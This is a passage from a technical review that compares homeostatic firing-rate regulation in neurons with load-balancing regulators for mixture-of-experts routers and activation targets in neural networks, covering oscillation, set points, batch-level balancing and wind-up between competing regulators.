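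Han and Zhong's second result replaces the fixed scores with random draws from an unchanging distribution for each expert. The correction is proportional to the load error, with a gain that shrinks as 1/n at step n. They prove that the expected total shortfall, compared with using the best fixed biases from the start, grows only as the logarithm of the number of steps. The shrinking gain eventually eliminates oscillation, but it also makes the regulator increasingly slow to adjust to changes in the data.

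In the 1-billion-parameter models, the average imbalance at the end of training was almost the same with the shrinking gain (0.0889) as with the sign rule (0.0893). Hernanz (2026) points out in *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* that the scores in both proofs do not respond to the biases. In real training the scores can respond, because an expert that receives more tokens learns from them.

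### When reinforcement overwhelms balance

Kiselev (2026), in *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*, models this reinforcement for two experts. Each time the router selects an expert, that expert's score rises a little, and all scores decay towards zero. If y is the difference between the two scores, then on average

dy/dt = R tanh(y/2T) − γy + h.

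R is the strength of the reinforcement, γ is the rate of decay and h is any built-in preference for one expert. The temperature T controls how evenly the softmax divides the tokens between the experts, and tanh(y/2T) is the difference between their shares.

With no built-in preference, equal loads are stable if R is at most 2γT. Above that, any small difference grows, and one expert ends up with more tokens than the other. The final imbalance increases continuously but steeply with R. The busier expert receives 59 per cent of the tokens when R is 1 per cent above 2γT, 75 per cent when it is 10 per cent above, and 93 per cent when it is 50 per cent above.

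When R is above the critical value, changes in h can make the load jump abruptly. For example, when γ = T = 1, R = 4 (twice the critical value) and h = 0, one expert receives 98 per cent of the tokens, and which one depends on history. The load switches to the other expert once h favours that expert by more than 1.07, and it does not switch back when h returns to zero. Because of this dependence on history, called hysteresis, removing the original cause of an imbalance may not restore balance.

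Subtracting a correction proportional to the load difference reduces R by the gain of that correction. Balance returns if the gain is at least R − 2γT. In Kiselev's simulations, the hysteresis nearly disappeared around that value.

The model has no routing bias, but we can add one that accumulates the load difference with gain K. Equal loads are then stable only if K is greater than R − 2γT, the same threshold as for the proportional correction. If K is slightly too small, the loads oscillate with growing swings, as firing rates do under a sliding threshold that averages for too long. The bias must therefore act faster than the router's reinforcement, but it overshoots if it acts too strongly, because its corrections arrive a batch late.

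Kiselev also trained small networks with two experts, including a network that classified handwritten digits. As the built-in preference grew, the load became more uneven and accuracy fell. A balancing loss reduced both effects. These networks ran only one expert per input. Unlike the equation, they could get stuck in states where an unused expert hardly ever recovered.

### Oscillation in real training runs

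To measure oscillation in their model with 64 experts per layer, Hou and Yurtsever recorded every expert's load error over the last 2,000 steps and calculated how much of the variation occurred at each frequency. With the linear integrator at its normal gain, a narrow peak appeared at a period of two steps, where an expert is overloaded on one batch and underloaded on the next. That frequency's share of the total variation was 17 times as large as without balancing. In the simple loop above, this alternation occurs when a is above 1, so some experts were probably sensitive enough to their biases to exceed that threshold.

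At this gain, the oscillation was a minor side effect. The integrator also halved the share of variation with periods of 100 steps or more, from 26 to 13 per cent. This slow variation is the lasting imbalance that a regulator should remove.

Much higher gains caused oscillation. Hou and Yurtsever tested nine integral gains with 16, 32 and 64 experts. For each number of experts, a middle range of gains worked, while lower and higher gains failed. With gains of 0.00003 or less, some experts stayed nearly unused because their biases grew too slowly. With the largest gains, MaxVio reached its maximum of 7, so one expert in each layer received every token. Yet no expert was underused over 2,000 steps, so the overload must have kept moving from one expert to another. They identify this as a sustained oscillation. MaxVio alone would not distinguish it from ordinary collapse, in which the same expert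 stays overloaded.

Loop strength may also help explain why models with more experts needed lower gains. The same bias moves more tokens when the scores are smaller.

Proportional control oscillated too. With one step of delay, it becomes unstable when the loop strength exceeds 1. At the highest gain Hou and Yurtsever tried, 97 per cent of successive changes in bias reversed direction, and only 58 per cent of the experts received any tokens in a typical step.

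The evidence for the sign rule in large models is less direct. According to Hernanz, the developers of the language model Trinity Large damp their bias updates because they suspect that undamped updates oscillate near balance, and Kimi K3's report says that a fixed step either adapts slowly or oscillates.

Hernanz's experiments show that biases that adjust too slowly can leave experts overloaded. In small language models trained with the optimizer Muon, the inputs to the first layer of experts had a large component in common, which tilted the routing of every token toward similar experts. The sign rule took hundreds of steps to cancel this tilt, and meanwhile the busiest expert received on average four to seven times its equal share. With a step size of 0.001, two biases can move apart by at most 0.002 per update, and in the smaller model the largest difference between biases in that layer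 averaged 0.194 over training. A gap of that size takes at least 97 updates to open. Making the step size four times larger removed most of the overload.

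## Choosing the target: what level, for which units, averaged over what

A stable loop can hold a unit just as steadily at a useless level, so the designer of a regulator must choose the level, decide whether all units share it, and decide which inputs or how much time to average over. With neurons, experimenters must first find out whether a target exists.

### Set points and balance points

A quantity can settle at a level that no part of the system encodes. For example, when a tap runs into a leaking bucket, the leak speeds up as the water gets deeper, so the water rises until it leaks out as fast as it flows in. If someone scoops out a litre, the water returns to the same depth. That depth is a balance point, whereas a set point is a value that a regulator compares with its measurement of the quantity.

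A regulator can settle away from its set point. The leaky integrator described earlier had a target of 5 but settled at 6, where its correction and its leak cancelled. The balancing loss likewise pushes toward equal loads, but the loads settle where its gradient cancels the task gradient.

A system with only a balance point, like the bucket, also recovers from a brief disturbance, so a lasting disturbance is a better test for a set point. If the tap stays further open, the water settles at a new depth, whereas an integral regulator brings its quantity all the way back to the target. But a strong proportional regulator does nearly the same. With a gain of 40 and a target of 5, the example unit settles at 5.12 for a baseline of 10 and at 5.17 for a baseline of 12, a difference too small to detect in recordings from neurons.

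A better test is to change the suspected set point itself. The regulator should not resist this change, and afterwards it should correct disturbances in both directions back to the new level. The same test can tell a moved set point from a damaged regulator:

| What a drug changes | Level after a few days | Effect of a further disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| activity only | the old level | activity returns to the old level |
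| the set point | a new level | activity returns to the new level |
| the strength of the feedback | a new level | activity returns partly or not at all |

Styr, Gonen and colleagues (2019), in *Mitochondrial Regulation of the Hippocampal Firing Rate Set Point and Seizure Susceptibility*, ran this test on cultured hippocampal neurons. They used teriflunomide, a drug that blocks the enzyme DHODH in mitochondria, which supply most of a cell's energy. The mean firing rate fell from 5.43 to 2.46 spikes per second and stayed low for two days. The neurons did not compensate. Their miniature excitatory currents shrank from 25.4 to 18.7 pA, whereas upward scaling would have enlarged them. Blocking inhibition still raised the neurons' firing rate about eightfold, so they were able to fire faster.

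With teriflunomide still present, the researchers added baclofen, which reduces firing. The rate dropped further, then climbed back over two days to the lowered level, well below the original 5.43. In other cultures they added TBOA, which raises firing by slowing the removal of glutamate, and the rate came back down to the lowered level within a day. A low dose of another mitochondrial drug, Bam15, also caused a lasting drop in firing, of about 42 per cent, but those networks recovered poorly from baclofen. Teriflunomide therefore fits the middle row of the table, and Bam15 fits the last.

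This is good evidence that the level a network defends can move while its feedback keeps working. It does not show that neurons encode a firing rate as such. Suppose that a neuron regulates its calcium concentration c, which consists of a resting level c₀ plus an amount s for each spike per second:

c = c₀ + s r, so at a calcium target c* the rate is r = (c* − c₀)/s.

With c* = 10, c₀ = 2 and s = 1.6, the neuron holds its rate at 5. If c₀ rises to 6, it holds its rate at 2.5, although its calcium target has not changed. In the same way, a heating system with a thermometer that reads too high keeps a room too cold.

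Styr and colleagues did find more resting calcium under teriflunomide, which in this model would lower the set point, but they also found that each spike let in less calcium, which would raise the set point. They made these measurements in nerve endings, whereas the homeostatic sensor is probably in the cell body. They also leave open whether the drug acts on a sensor or on the mechanism that corrects the rate. In living mice, teriflunomide cut the mean rate of hippocampal neurons from 2.9 to 1.2 spikes per second, but the researchers did not then disturb activity again, so the evidence for a moved set point comes only from cultures.

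### One target or many

Neurons in the visual cortex have different firing rates. As described earlier, each returned to its own rate after eye closure. The review *Variance and invariance of neuronal long-term representations* adds that the same cells had stable average rates before the closure.

These individual rates are very unequal. *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex* reports that rates across neurons in the rat follow a lognormal distribution, meaning their logarithms form a bell curve. *Sleep Promotes, and Sleep Loss Inhibits, Selective Changes in Firing Rate* finds roughly the same in visual cortex, although most groups of neurons departed measurably from an exact lognormal. According to *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part II)*, most evidence points to distributions with a long tail and a peak just below 1 spike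 per second.

If firing rates follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 1 spike per second, and the natural logarithm of the rate has a standard deviation of 1, the busiest tenth of the neurons produce 39 per cent of all spikes and the quieter half produce 16 per cent. Differences in rate between neurons also seem to persist during strong activity. *Logarithmic distributions prove that intrinsic learning is Hebbian* reports that a neuron with a low average rate never reaches the rate of a busy one, even when fully activated.

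If every neuron had the same target rate and accurate integral control, their rates would converge. Weak regulation could leave the rates unequal, but then each neuron would recover only partly from a lasting disturbance. Unequal rates, together with each neuron's recovery to its own rate, therefore suggest that target rates differ. They could differ even if all neurons had the same calcium target. In the equation above, a neuron that takes in half as much calcium per spike has twice the target rate.

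Experts have equal targets because one overloaded expert could delay the whole layer. If the loads of 64 experts followed the lognormal distribution in the example, the busiest would typically receive about six times an equal share, for a MaxVio of about 5. This reason for equal targets does not apply to neurons, since a busy neuron does not delay its neighbours.

An ordinary processor takes the same time to compute a ReLU unit whether or not its output is zero, so a unit that is often active doesn't slow down the rest of its layer either. A common firing rate for all units is therefore worth imposing only if it helps learning. Robine and colleagues found that a 50 per cent target helped in most of the networks they tested, but not in their best one on continual ImageNet.

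Their other results also show that quite different distributions can work about equally well. On class-incremental CIFAR-100, continual backpropagation kept most units at rates of 10 to 30 per cent, much like networks trained from scratch, and reached 76.7 per cent accuracy. Pulling the weights towards their initial values kept most units near 50 per cent and reached 76.9 per cent accuracy.

### The case for 50 per cent

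The argument for a rate of 50 per cent comes from information theory. If a unit is on for a fraction p of inputs, the entropy of its on–off state is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

The entropy of a unit that is on with probability p is the average information gained by learning whether it is on. It peaks at 1 bit when p is 50 per cent. At 10 per cent it is 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.152 ≈ 0.47 bits, and at 1 per cent it is 0.08 bits. The curve is nearly flat around the peak, so a rate of 40 per cent still gives 0.97 bits.

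Robine and colleagues connect this to what a network can compute. As long as the same ReLUs are on, the network applies a single linear function plus a constant. It can respond nonlinearly only by switching between on–off patterns. If the patterns have a joint entropy of H bits, the effective number of patterns is 2^H. Ten independent units that are each on 50 per cent of the time give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 effective patterns, but at 10 per cent they give only about 26. The researchers argue that a network that uses more patterns can more easily learn to separate new inputs.

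The argument is based only on whether a unit is on, although the size of its output also carries information. A unit that is always on has an on–off entropy of zero and adds no nonlinearity, but it still passes its entire weighted sum to the next layer.

It also treats every distinction between inputs as equally useful. Suppose a unit detects something that occurs in 1 per cent of images. Lowering its threshold until it fires on half of all images raises its entropy but makes it a worse detector. In a sparse code, each input activates only a few of many units, so an active unit can stand for something specific. The sparse autoencoder described earlier has 8,192 features, of which 64 are active at a time, so their average firing rate is 0.8 per cent. With a target of 50 per cent, its code would no longer be sparse.

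Sparse codes may also favour unequal firing rates. *An Efficient Coding Hypothesis Links Sparsity and Selectivity of Neural Responses* reports that a lognormal distribution best fitted the firing rates of model neurons that code birdsong efficiently.

### Dependence between units

Units that fire together carry less information than their separate entropies suggest. For M units,

H(all units) = H(unit 1) + … + H(unit M) − TC,

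where TC, the total correlation, measures how far the units depend on one another. Two units that always fire on the same half of the inputs have 1 bit between them. Two independent units at 20 per cent have 1.44 bits. Moving every unit to 50 per cent therefore need not increase the joint entropy, if the units become more alike in the process.

Robine and colleagues checked for this. The exact total correlation is impossible to compute for a large network, so they estimated it by measuring the dependence between every pair of units and adding up the strongest links that connect all the units without forming a loop. The 50 per cent target kept the sum of the units' separate entropies close to its maximum. The estimated total correlation also rose, but by much less.

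This estimate can miss dependence among three or more units. For example, if two units each fire independently on half the inputs, and a third fires whenever exactly one of them does, every pair is independent. The estimated total correlation is then zero and the estimated joint entropy is 3 bits, but the true joint entropy is 2 bits because the first two units determine the third. The measurements therefore give an upper limit on the joint entropy, as the researchers acknowledge. The limit was higher with the 50 per cent target, and the ranking by entropy matched the ranking by accuracy, but neither result proves that the network used more patterns.

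### The cost of being active

Activity is also expensive for a neuron, which uses energy to restore its ion balance after every spike. Suppose that being active costs R times as much as being idle. The rate that gives the most information per unit of energy then satisfies

p = (1 − p)^R.

The activity rate that carries the most information per unit of energy depends on R, the energy an active unit uses divided by the energy an inactive unit uses. The best rate is 50 per cent if R is 1, 16.5 per cent if R is 10, and about 3 per cent if R is 100. A population can make up for low rates with more units. At 10 per cent, 213 independent units can carry the same 100 bits as 100 independent units at 50 per cent, with only 21 active on average instead of 50.

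Cortical neurons are silent most of the time. *Optimizing BCPNN Learning Rule for Memory Access* cites an estimate of about 0.1 spikes per second for higher cortical areas. Even at 1 spike per second, a neuron is active in only 1 per cent of 10-millisecond windows, but the same neuron would fire at least once in about half of all 0.7-second windows. Converting a neuron's firing rate to a percentage therefore requires choosing a window, whereas an artificial unit's percentage is taken over a definite number of inputs.

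Low firing rates save little energy in an ordinary ReLU layer, because the hardware does the same multiplications whether or not a unit is active. The case for a 50 per cent rate is therefore stronger there than in the brain, but 50 per cent is still only a rough guide to the best rate, as Robine and colleagues say.

### Which feature of firing recovers

Neurons may regulate something other than their own average rate. *Homeostatic Regulation of Spike Rate within Bursts in Two Distinct Preparations* (Lakhani, Gonzalez-Islas and colleagues, 2024) mentions proposals that they instead regulate the average rate of a whole population, their response to a sensory stimulus, or how close the network is to criticality, a state between activity that dies out and activity that grows uncontrollably.

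They suggest the spike rate within bursts as the target. Cultured cortical neurons fire mostly in bursts that involve much of the network. If a culture produces 160 spikes per second during bursts and has a one-second burst every four seconds, its bursts contribute an average of 40 spikes per second. If the bursts become half as frequent, that average falls to 20, although the rate within bursts stays at 160.

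The researchers, from the laboratory that ran the light experiments on scaling, blocked inhibition in cultures of mouse cortex with bicuculline and recorded for 24 hours. They expressed recovery as a percentage of the initial change. For example, a feature that rose to five times its normal value in the first hour and was at twice normal after a day had a recovery of (5 − 2)/(5 − 1), or 75 per cent. A negative value means that the feature moved further from normal after the initial change.

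| Feature | Average recovery (%) | Standard deviation between cultures |
|---|---|---|
| Spike rate within bursts | 90 | 17 |
| Burst frequency | 74 | 73 |
| Burst duration | 47 | 40 |
| Spike rate between bursts | −3 | 153 |
| Overall spike rate | −37 | 260 |

The rate within bursts rose in every culture within half an hour and was back to normal after about six hours. The overall rate rose three- to fourfold in some cultures and fell nearly to zero in others. After a day, the average overall rate across all the cultures had returned to the level of untreated ones, but individual cultures were above, below or at that level. An average over many cultures or cells can therefore look regulated even when hardly any of them are regulated individually.

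The percentages somewhat favour the rate within bursts, because that feature changed most consistently. If a feature rises by a tenth in the first hour and is three-tenths above normal a day later, its recovery is −200 per cent. Such small initial changes can produce the huge variation in the lower rows.

Experiments on spinal cords from chick embryos gave a similar result. GABA excites neurons at that age, so blocking it lowered the overall spike rate, which stayed low for the three hours of recording. The spike rate within bursts rose in four of five cords, then returned to normal. These bursts drive the embryo's kicking movements, so keeping the rate within them steady could keep the movements steady.

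It is less certain that the rate within bursts has a set point. Lakhani and colleagues raised it but did not lower it. They suggest that it may then have fallen partly because the neurons' resting voltage had risen so far that their sodium channels stopped working. That would limit firing without reference to a target. Nobody has yet shifted the rate within bursts and then disturbed it in both directions, as Styr's group did for the mean rate.

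The recordings are also short compared with the days that overall firing took to recover in visual cortex. Neurons might take hours to restore their firing rate within bursts and days to restore their overall rate.

### Balancing a small batch or a large one

The statistic is simpler for the experts in a mixture-of-experts network, since it is a count of the tokens routed to each one, but engineers must still decide which tokens to count together. During training, each processor handles a micro-batch of only a few sequences. Many training programs compute the balancing loss within each micro-batch and then average the losses.

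Suppose one micro-batch contains only computer code and another only prose, and the router confidently sends the code to expert A and the prose to expert B. Over both micro-batches, the loads are equal, so with two experts and α = 1, the balancing loss is 2 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 1, its value at perfect balance. But within each micro-batch, one expert receives everything, so the loss computed there is 2 × (1 × 1 + 0 × 0) = 2. Training on the per-micro-batch loss therefore pushes the router to send some of the code and some of the prose to each expert.

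Qiu and colleagues replaced the local load fractions with fractions for the whole batch. This requires the processors to exchange only one count per expert. When a batch is too large to process at once, it is processed in parts, and a buffer adds up the counts. The table gives perplexity for a model with 3.4 billion parameters and 64 experts per layer, after training on 120 billion tokens in sequences of 4,096.

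| Sequences counted together | Balancing loss | Sign rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.17 | 8.52 |
| 32 | 8.06 | – |
| 512 | 8.04 | 8.08 |

Using a larger sample mattered more for the sign rule than for the loss. Larger models improved too. In one with 15 billion parameters, increasing the sample from 16 sequences to 512 lowered perplexity from 5.78 to 5.60.

A larger sample is less noisy and more varied, so the researchers tested which mattered. They drew tokens at random from the whole batch, but only as many as a micro-batch contains. Perplexity was 8.04, the same as with the full batch, so the improvement came from variety.

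Weakening the balancing loss did not solve the problem. When load was balanced within every four sequences, reducing the loss coefficient to a half or an eighth left perplexity between 8.15 and 8.17. The fault lay in the target of equal load within every few sequences rather than in the strength of the loss.

The choice also mattered early in training. In longer runs of 100,000 steps, perplexity was 7.38 with two sequences throughout and 7.20 with 512. Switching from two to 512 after 10,000 steps gave 7.28, and switching after 50,000 gave 7.32. Many of the router's choices had apparently become fixed in the first 10,000 steps.

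Balancing load only across the whole batch can slow training, because some units may be temporarily overloaded within a micro-batch. In a 43-billion-parameter model, each step took 1.64 seconds, compared with 1.55 when load was balanced within each micro-batch. Adding a micro-batch balancing loss with a hundredth of the weight of the whole-batch loss reduced the step time to 1.59 seconds and raised perplexity only from 5.78 to 5.80.

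### Balancing over all the data

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training*, argue that even a whole batch is only a sample, and that the proper target is equal load over all the training data. A simple calculation shows why a loss computed on samples has a different target. Let P̂_i be the average score of expert i in one batch and P_i its average over all the data. If the load fractions roughly match the scores, the balancing loss is proportional to the sum of the P̂_i², and its average over batches is

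average of Σ P̂_i² = Σ P_i² + Σ variance of P̂_i.

The first sum on the right is lowest when the experts have equal scores overall. The second penalizes differences between batches, even if they cancel over the whole dataset. In the example with code and prose, the second sum contributes 1 of the total loss of 2. It is inversely proportional to the number of tokens in a batch when the tokens are chosen at random, but it remains large when every batch covers a single subject.

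The researchers' method keeps a running average m_i of each expert's score and uses it to set a price:

m_i ← (1 − η)m_i + ηP̂_i, price_i = log m_i + 1.

Training then adds αE Σ price_i P̂_i to the loss, holding each price_i constant during the gradient step. If one expert's average score is twice another's, its price_i is higher by log 2, or 0.69, so the router shifts towards the expert with the lower price_i. Each price_i depends on past batches as well as the present one.

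If this removes the bias from small samples, performance should depend less on batch size. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, for a model with 16 experts per layer.

| Method | Batch of 32 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing loss | 41.96 | 42.37 | 42.74 |
| Sign rule | 41.58 | 42.03 | 42.46 |
| φ-balancing | 42.88 | 43.02 | 43.18 |

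Accuracy varied less with φ-balancing, by 0.30 points instead of 0.78 or 0.88. But batch size also affects how well gradient descent works, and the researchers give no error bars for these figures.

The running average covers much less than all the data, so the method in effect balanced the load over roughly two batches. The best values of η were between 0.6 and 0.7, which means the latest batch made up about two-thirds of the average and the latest three about 96 per cent.

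Chen and colleagues also tried other formulas for price_i, keeping every other setting the same. With price_i = m_i, which corresponds to a squared penalty, MaxVio over held-out data was 0.61, compared with 0.10 for the logarithm. But when 16 experts are near balance, the logarithm changes 16 times as much as m_i for the same difference in load, so some of its advantage may come from stronger feedback.

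A longer running average would cover more data but respond more slowly to changes in the router. Counting tokens from many processors at once gives a varied sample without this delay. A neuron receives its inputs one after another, so it can get a varied sample only by averaging over a longer time.

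## Several regulators acting at once

A neuron can adjust its excitatory synapses, its inhibitory synapses and its ion channels, and all three may respond to the same change in firing. In an artificial network, gradient descent changes the weights while a separate rule adjusts thresholds or routing biases. Regulators acting together can fail to settle even if each would be stable alone. Parallel loops with the same target can oscillate because their gains add. Loops with different targets have a different problem, and lowering the gain only slows it down.

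### Wind-up

Two integral regulators with different targets for the same quantity produce wind-up, in which a correction grows without limit because its error never disappears. Suppose a unit has a baseline rate of 10 and two such regulators, A and B, with corrections u_A and u_B, so that its rate is r = 10 + u_A + u_B. A's target is 4 and B's is 6, and at every step each regulator adds a quarter of its error to its correction.

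| Step | Correction A | Correction B | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | −2.4 | −1.4 | 6.25 |
| 10 | −5.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 |
| 100 | −27.5 | 22.5 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | −252.5 | 247.5 | 5.0 |

The rate settles at 5, where A's error is −1 and B's is +1. These errors persist, so A's correction falls by 0.25 at every step and B's rises by the same amount. Because the rate stays constant, the unit would look well regulated in a recording of the rate alone.

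Real actuators have limits. If A's correction cannot go below −100, it reaches that limit after 390 steps and stops. B then brings the rate to 6. After that, only B can respond to disturbances in both directions.

Giving both loops the same target prevents wind-up but leaves the final corrections undetermined. With a target of 5, any two corrections that add up to −5 will reach it, including −2.5 and −2.5 or −100 and 95. Páscoa dos Santos and Verschure (2025), in *Excitatory-inhibitory homeostasis and bifurcation control in the Wilson-Cowan model of cortical dynamics*, describe two such loops in a model of a small cortical circuit. When excitatory firing is too high, one loop weakens excitatory synapses and the other strengthens inhibitory ones at the same speed. The two strengths start at 1 and 2.5, so they always add up to 3.5, and different starting strengths would lead to different final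 ones. Because both strengths change, neither has to change as much. In the model, this kept the circuit's fast rhythm within its normal range of frequencies.

### Regulating the mean and the spread

Two loops can have different targets and still settle if they regulate different features of the firing rate, such as its mean and how widely it varies. A neuron must control both to use its whole range of rates. In simulations by Miller and Cannon, a neuron with very weak synapses could have a reasonable mean rate yet hardly respond to its input, while one with very strong synapses was either silent or firing at its maximum.

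Their model has one loop for the threshold T and one for the synaptic strength g:

τ_T dT/dt = r − r_T

τ_g dg/dt = r_g² − r²

The first loop settles when the mean rate equals r_T, and the second when the mean of the squared rate equals r_g². The mean of a squared quantity is its squared mean plus its variance, so together the loops set the variance:

variance = r_g² − r_T².

With r_T = 10 Hz and r_g = 15 Hz, the variance is 225 − 100 = 125 Hz², so the standard deviation is about 11 Hz.

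In a linear neuron with firing rate r = gI − T (ignoring that real rates cannot be negative), changing T shifts only the mean rate, while changing g also scales the fluctuations. If the input I has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, the neuron needs g = 5.6 to reach its target standard deviation and T = 12.4 to reach its target mean. If the input's standard deviation then doubles while its mean stays the same, the loops lower g to 2.8 and T to 1.2, which restores the firing rate's original mean and variance. The neuron's synapses are now weaker but the neuron is more excitable, a combination that a single firing-rate regulator would not produce.

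If the targets are swapped, so that r_T is 15 and r_g is 10, the variance would have to be 100 − 225 = −125 Hz², which is impossible. A mean of 15 implies a mean square of at least 225, so when the first loop is at its target, the second is still weakening the synapses. When the mean square is 100, the mean is at most 10, so the first loop is still lowering the threshold. In Miller and Cannon's simulation of this case, neither quantity stabilized, and both kept changing until they reached levels no neuron could have.

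Cannon and Miller analysed the problem mathematically in an earlier paper, *Stable Control of Firing Rate Mean and Variance by Dual Homeostatic Mechanisms* (2017), using a version in which synaptic strength cannot become negative. With the targets swapped, the strength shrinks to zero. The other loop then holds the neuron at its target rate, but the neuron no longer receives any input.

### When two loops cooperate

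Cannon and Miller show that several conditions must hold for the pair to settle.

The firing rate has to vary much faster than the loops act. If the input is constant, the variance is zero, so the targets of 10 and 15 apply to the same number, which cannot meet both, and this produces wind-up. In a simulation with varying input, making homeostasis 50 times faster caused the neuron's settings to wander widely around their proper values, though they stayed within bounds.

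The loops also have to respond to different functions of the rate, and at most one of these can be linear, because two linear loops would both regulate the mean. Functions other than squaring can also work, since any two functions that curve by different amounts respond differently to the spread of the rate.

Whether two loops reach a stable balance depends on which one controls the threshold and which controls synaptic strength. If the threshold loop responds to the square of the rate and the synaptic loop to the rate itself, then for some targets a balance exists but is unstable. When the mean is too low and the variance too high, the neuron needs weaker synapses and a lower threshold. But the low mean makes the synaptic loop strengthen the synapses, and the high variance can make the threshold loop raise the threshold. For a stable balance, the loop that responds to the more strongly curved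 function of the rate has to control synaptic strength, because synaptic strength affects the variance more than the threshold does.

Finally, the neuron must be able to reach the required mean and variance. If noise inside the cell gives the rate a variance of 150 Hz², no synaptic strength can bring it down to 125. In Cannon and Miller's simulation of such a case, synaptic strength fell towards zero and excitability never settled.

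On–off loops have similar limits. In one of Miller and Cannon's examples, the threshold keeps the firing rate above 1 Hz for half the time and synaptic strength keeps it above 15 Hz for a tenth of the time, and the two loops work together. Swapping the fractions would require the neuron to fire above 15 Hz for half the time but above 1 Hz for only a tenth, which is impossible. In the simulation with swapped fractions, the firing rate still looked controlled, but synaptic strength and threshold both kept rising.

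### Does a neuron have one regulator or two?

Neurons adjust both synapses and channels, but a single regulator could control both, since both adjustments probably depend on the pathway from calcium through the enzyme CaMKIV. The neuron has one regulator with two outputs if the error accumulates before this pathway branches, and two regulators if it accumulates afterwards, for example in the number of receptors or channels in the membrane.

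To find out, Miller and Cannon suggest disturbing a neuron's firing for long enough that it compensates, then measuring CaMKIV activity once the firing rate has recovered. If CaMKIV activity has also returned to its earlier level, it only tracks the firing rate, and the error must accumulate downstream. If it remains shifted, CaMKIV may itself hold the accumulated correction for both outputs. It would also help to know whether synapses and excitability ever change in opposite directions, as in the linear example.

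Two regulators late in the pathway would also have trouble controlling variance, because each chemical step smooths out the fluctuations they rely on. Smoothing over ten seconds cuts the variance of tenth-of-a-second fluctuations about a hundredfold. A steeply rising response can restore some of that variance, and calcium signalling may have one, since the protein calmodulin is fully active only when it has bound four calcium ions. In Miller and Cannon's simulations, a pair of loops with a cubic response did better than the best single regulator even when the synaptic loop's target was twice the minimum needed to avoid a negative variance. Without the cubic response, exceeding that minimum by 15 per cent caused wind-up and made the pair worse than the single regulator. The simulations show what two regulators would require, but they don't establish whether neurons have them.

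The conflict is much easier to avoid if the loops measure different things. Some of the experiments described earlier suggest that lost transmission triggers the upward scaling of excitatory synapses, while other mechanisms respond to firing. Suppose one loop holds the synaptic drive wx at 10 by adjusting the strength w, and another holds the rate wx − T at 5 by adjusting the threshold T. For any constant input x, the only solution is w = 10/x and T = 5. Neither loop needs a fluctuating signal or a curved response. However, loops that measure different things can still have incompatible targets. If every neuron in a group regulates its own rate toward 6 while another loop pushes the group's average toward 5, wind-up occurs again.

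### A threshold offset against a learned bias

Gradient descent also accumulates corrections, since each weight equals its starting value minus the step size times the sum of past gradients. Its effective target for a unit's activity is the level that minimizes the loss. A homeostatic rule with a different target can therefore produce wind-up even if no other regulator has been added.

Robine and colleagues ran into this problem with their threshold rule, because the rule's offset β and the preceding layer's learned bias shift the same signal. The unit's firing rate therefore depends only on their sum.

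Suppose that at the target firing rate, the task gradient lowers the bias by 0.0002 per batch. To offset this, the rule has to raise β by 0.001 about once every five batches. After 100,000 batches, the bias has fallen by 20, β has risen by 20, and the firing rate is still on target. If the task gradient lowers the bias by more than 0.001 per batch, the rule's fixed steps are too small to offset it, and the rate falls below its target.

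Robine and colleagues place a BatchNorm layer before the offset. This layer cancels the bias, but its own learned shift can act as the bias did. An L2 penalty on the shift would stop the growth, because the penalty's pull towards zero would eventually match the task gradient. However, the researchers apply their L2 penalty only to weights, not to biases or normalization parameters.

The learned biases in BatchNorm did grow in response to the offset. On class-incremental CIFAR-100, the network with a 50 per cent target had the largest parameters of the eight methods compared. This was partly because networks with more active units generally had larger weights. The growth did no visible harm, as this network was also the most accurate of the eight. Removing the learned bias from BatchNorm eliminates the parameter that opposes the offset, although the weights can still alter the firing rate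 by changing the shape of the signal's distribution.

### Drift and clipping in routing biases

Routing biases can drift without conflict with the task. If 36 of 64 experts are underloaded and 28 overloaded in every batch, DeepSeek's sign rule with its usual step of 0.001 raises the average bias by 0.000125 per batch, or 12.5 over 100,000 batches.

The drift does not affect the selection of experts, but it can block small updates if the computer stores the biases with low precision. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart, so adding 0.001 to a bias of 12.5 would leave it unchanged. Re-centering, which subtracts the average bias from every bias after each update, prevents the drift.

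Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging*, needed more than re-centering when they trained a model with 16 experts on 1.55 million brain scans. The sign rule did not keep the loads stable, so they made three changes:

1. Make each correction proportional to the relative load error.
2. Re-center the biases after each update.
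3. Clip every bias to the range from −0.3 to 0.3.

Together, these changes reliably prevented the load from collapsing onto a few experts. The researchers do not report how much each contributed, but the second, re-centering, probably did little by itself. Load errors always add up to zero because any excess on one expert is matched by a shortfall on others. Proportional corrections therefore don't change the average bias, and re-centering only removes rounding errors and the effects of clipping.

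Clipping is a standard defence against wind-up, in which a correction grows far beyond its useful range and then takes a long time to come back. At 0.001 per batch, a bias that had reached 5 would need 4,700 batches to return to 0.3. But a clipped regulator may be unable to reach its target. With biases limited to between −0.3 and 0.3, no two can differ by more than 0.6, so the rule cannot move a token from one expert to the other if the router's scores for them differ by more than that.

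In ordinary routers, the gap between two experts' biases is limited even without clipping. Sigmoid and softmax scores lie between 0 and 1, so if one expert's bias exceeds another's by more than 1, the first expert ranks above the second for every token. The first expert then receives at least as many tokens, so neither the sign rule nor a proportional correction can widen the gap. A ReLU offset has no such limit, because the learned bias it opposes can grow indefinitely.

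### A local rule that changes trained weights

A homeostatic rule can also change the trained weights, as synaptic scaling does in a neuron. In *Adaptive self-organized criticality in deep neural networks*, Vock and Meisel (2026) tested a rule meant to keep a deep network near criticality, where signals neither die out nor grow as they pass from layer to layer.

They define a unit's activity as the standard deviation of its output across a batch of images, so a unit that gives the same output for every image has zero activity. The threshold for comparison is the average activity of the input pixels. After each batch, the rule picks half the units at random and changes 1 per cent of each one's incoming weights:

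- If the unit's activity is below the threshold, the chosen weights move away from zero by a fixed step c.
- If it is above the threshold, they move towards zero by c.

Like the sign rule, this accumulates fixed steps whose direction depends on the error.

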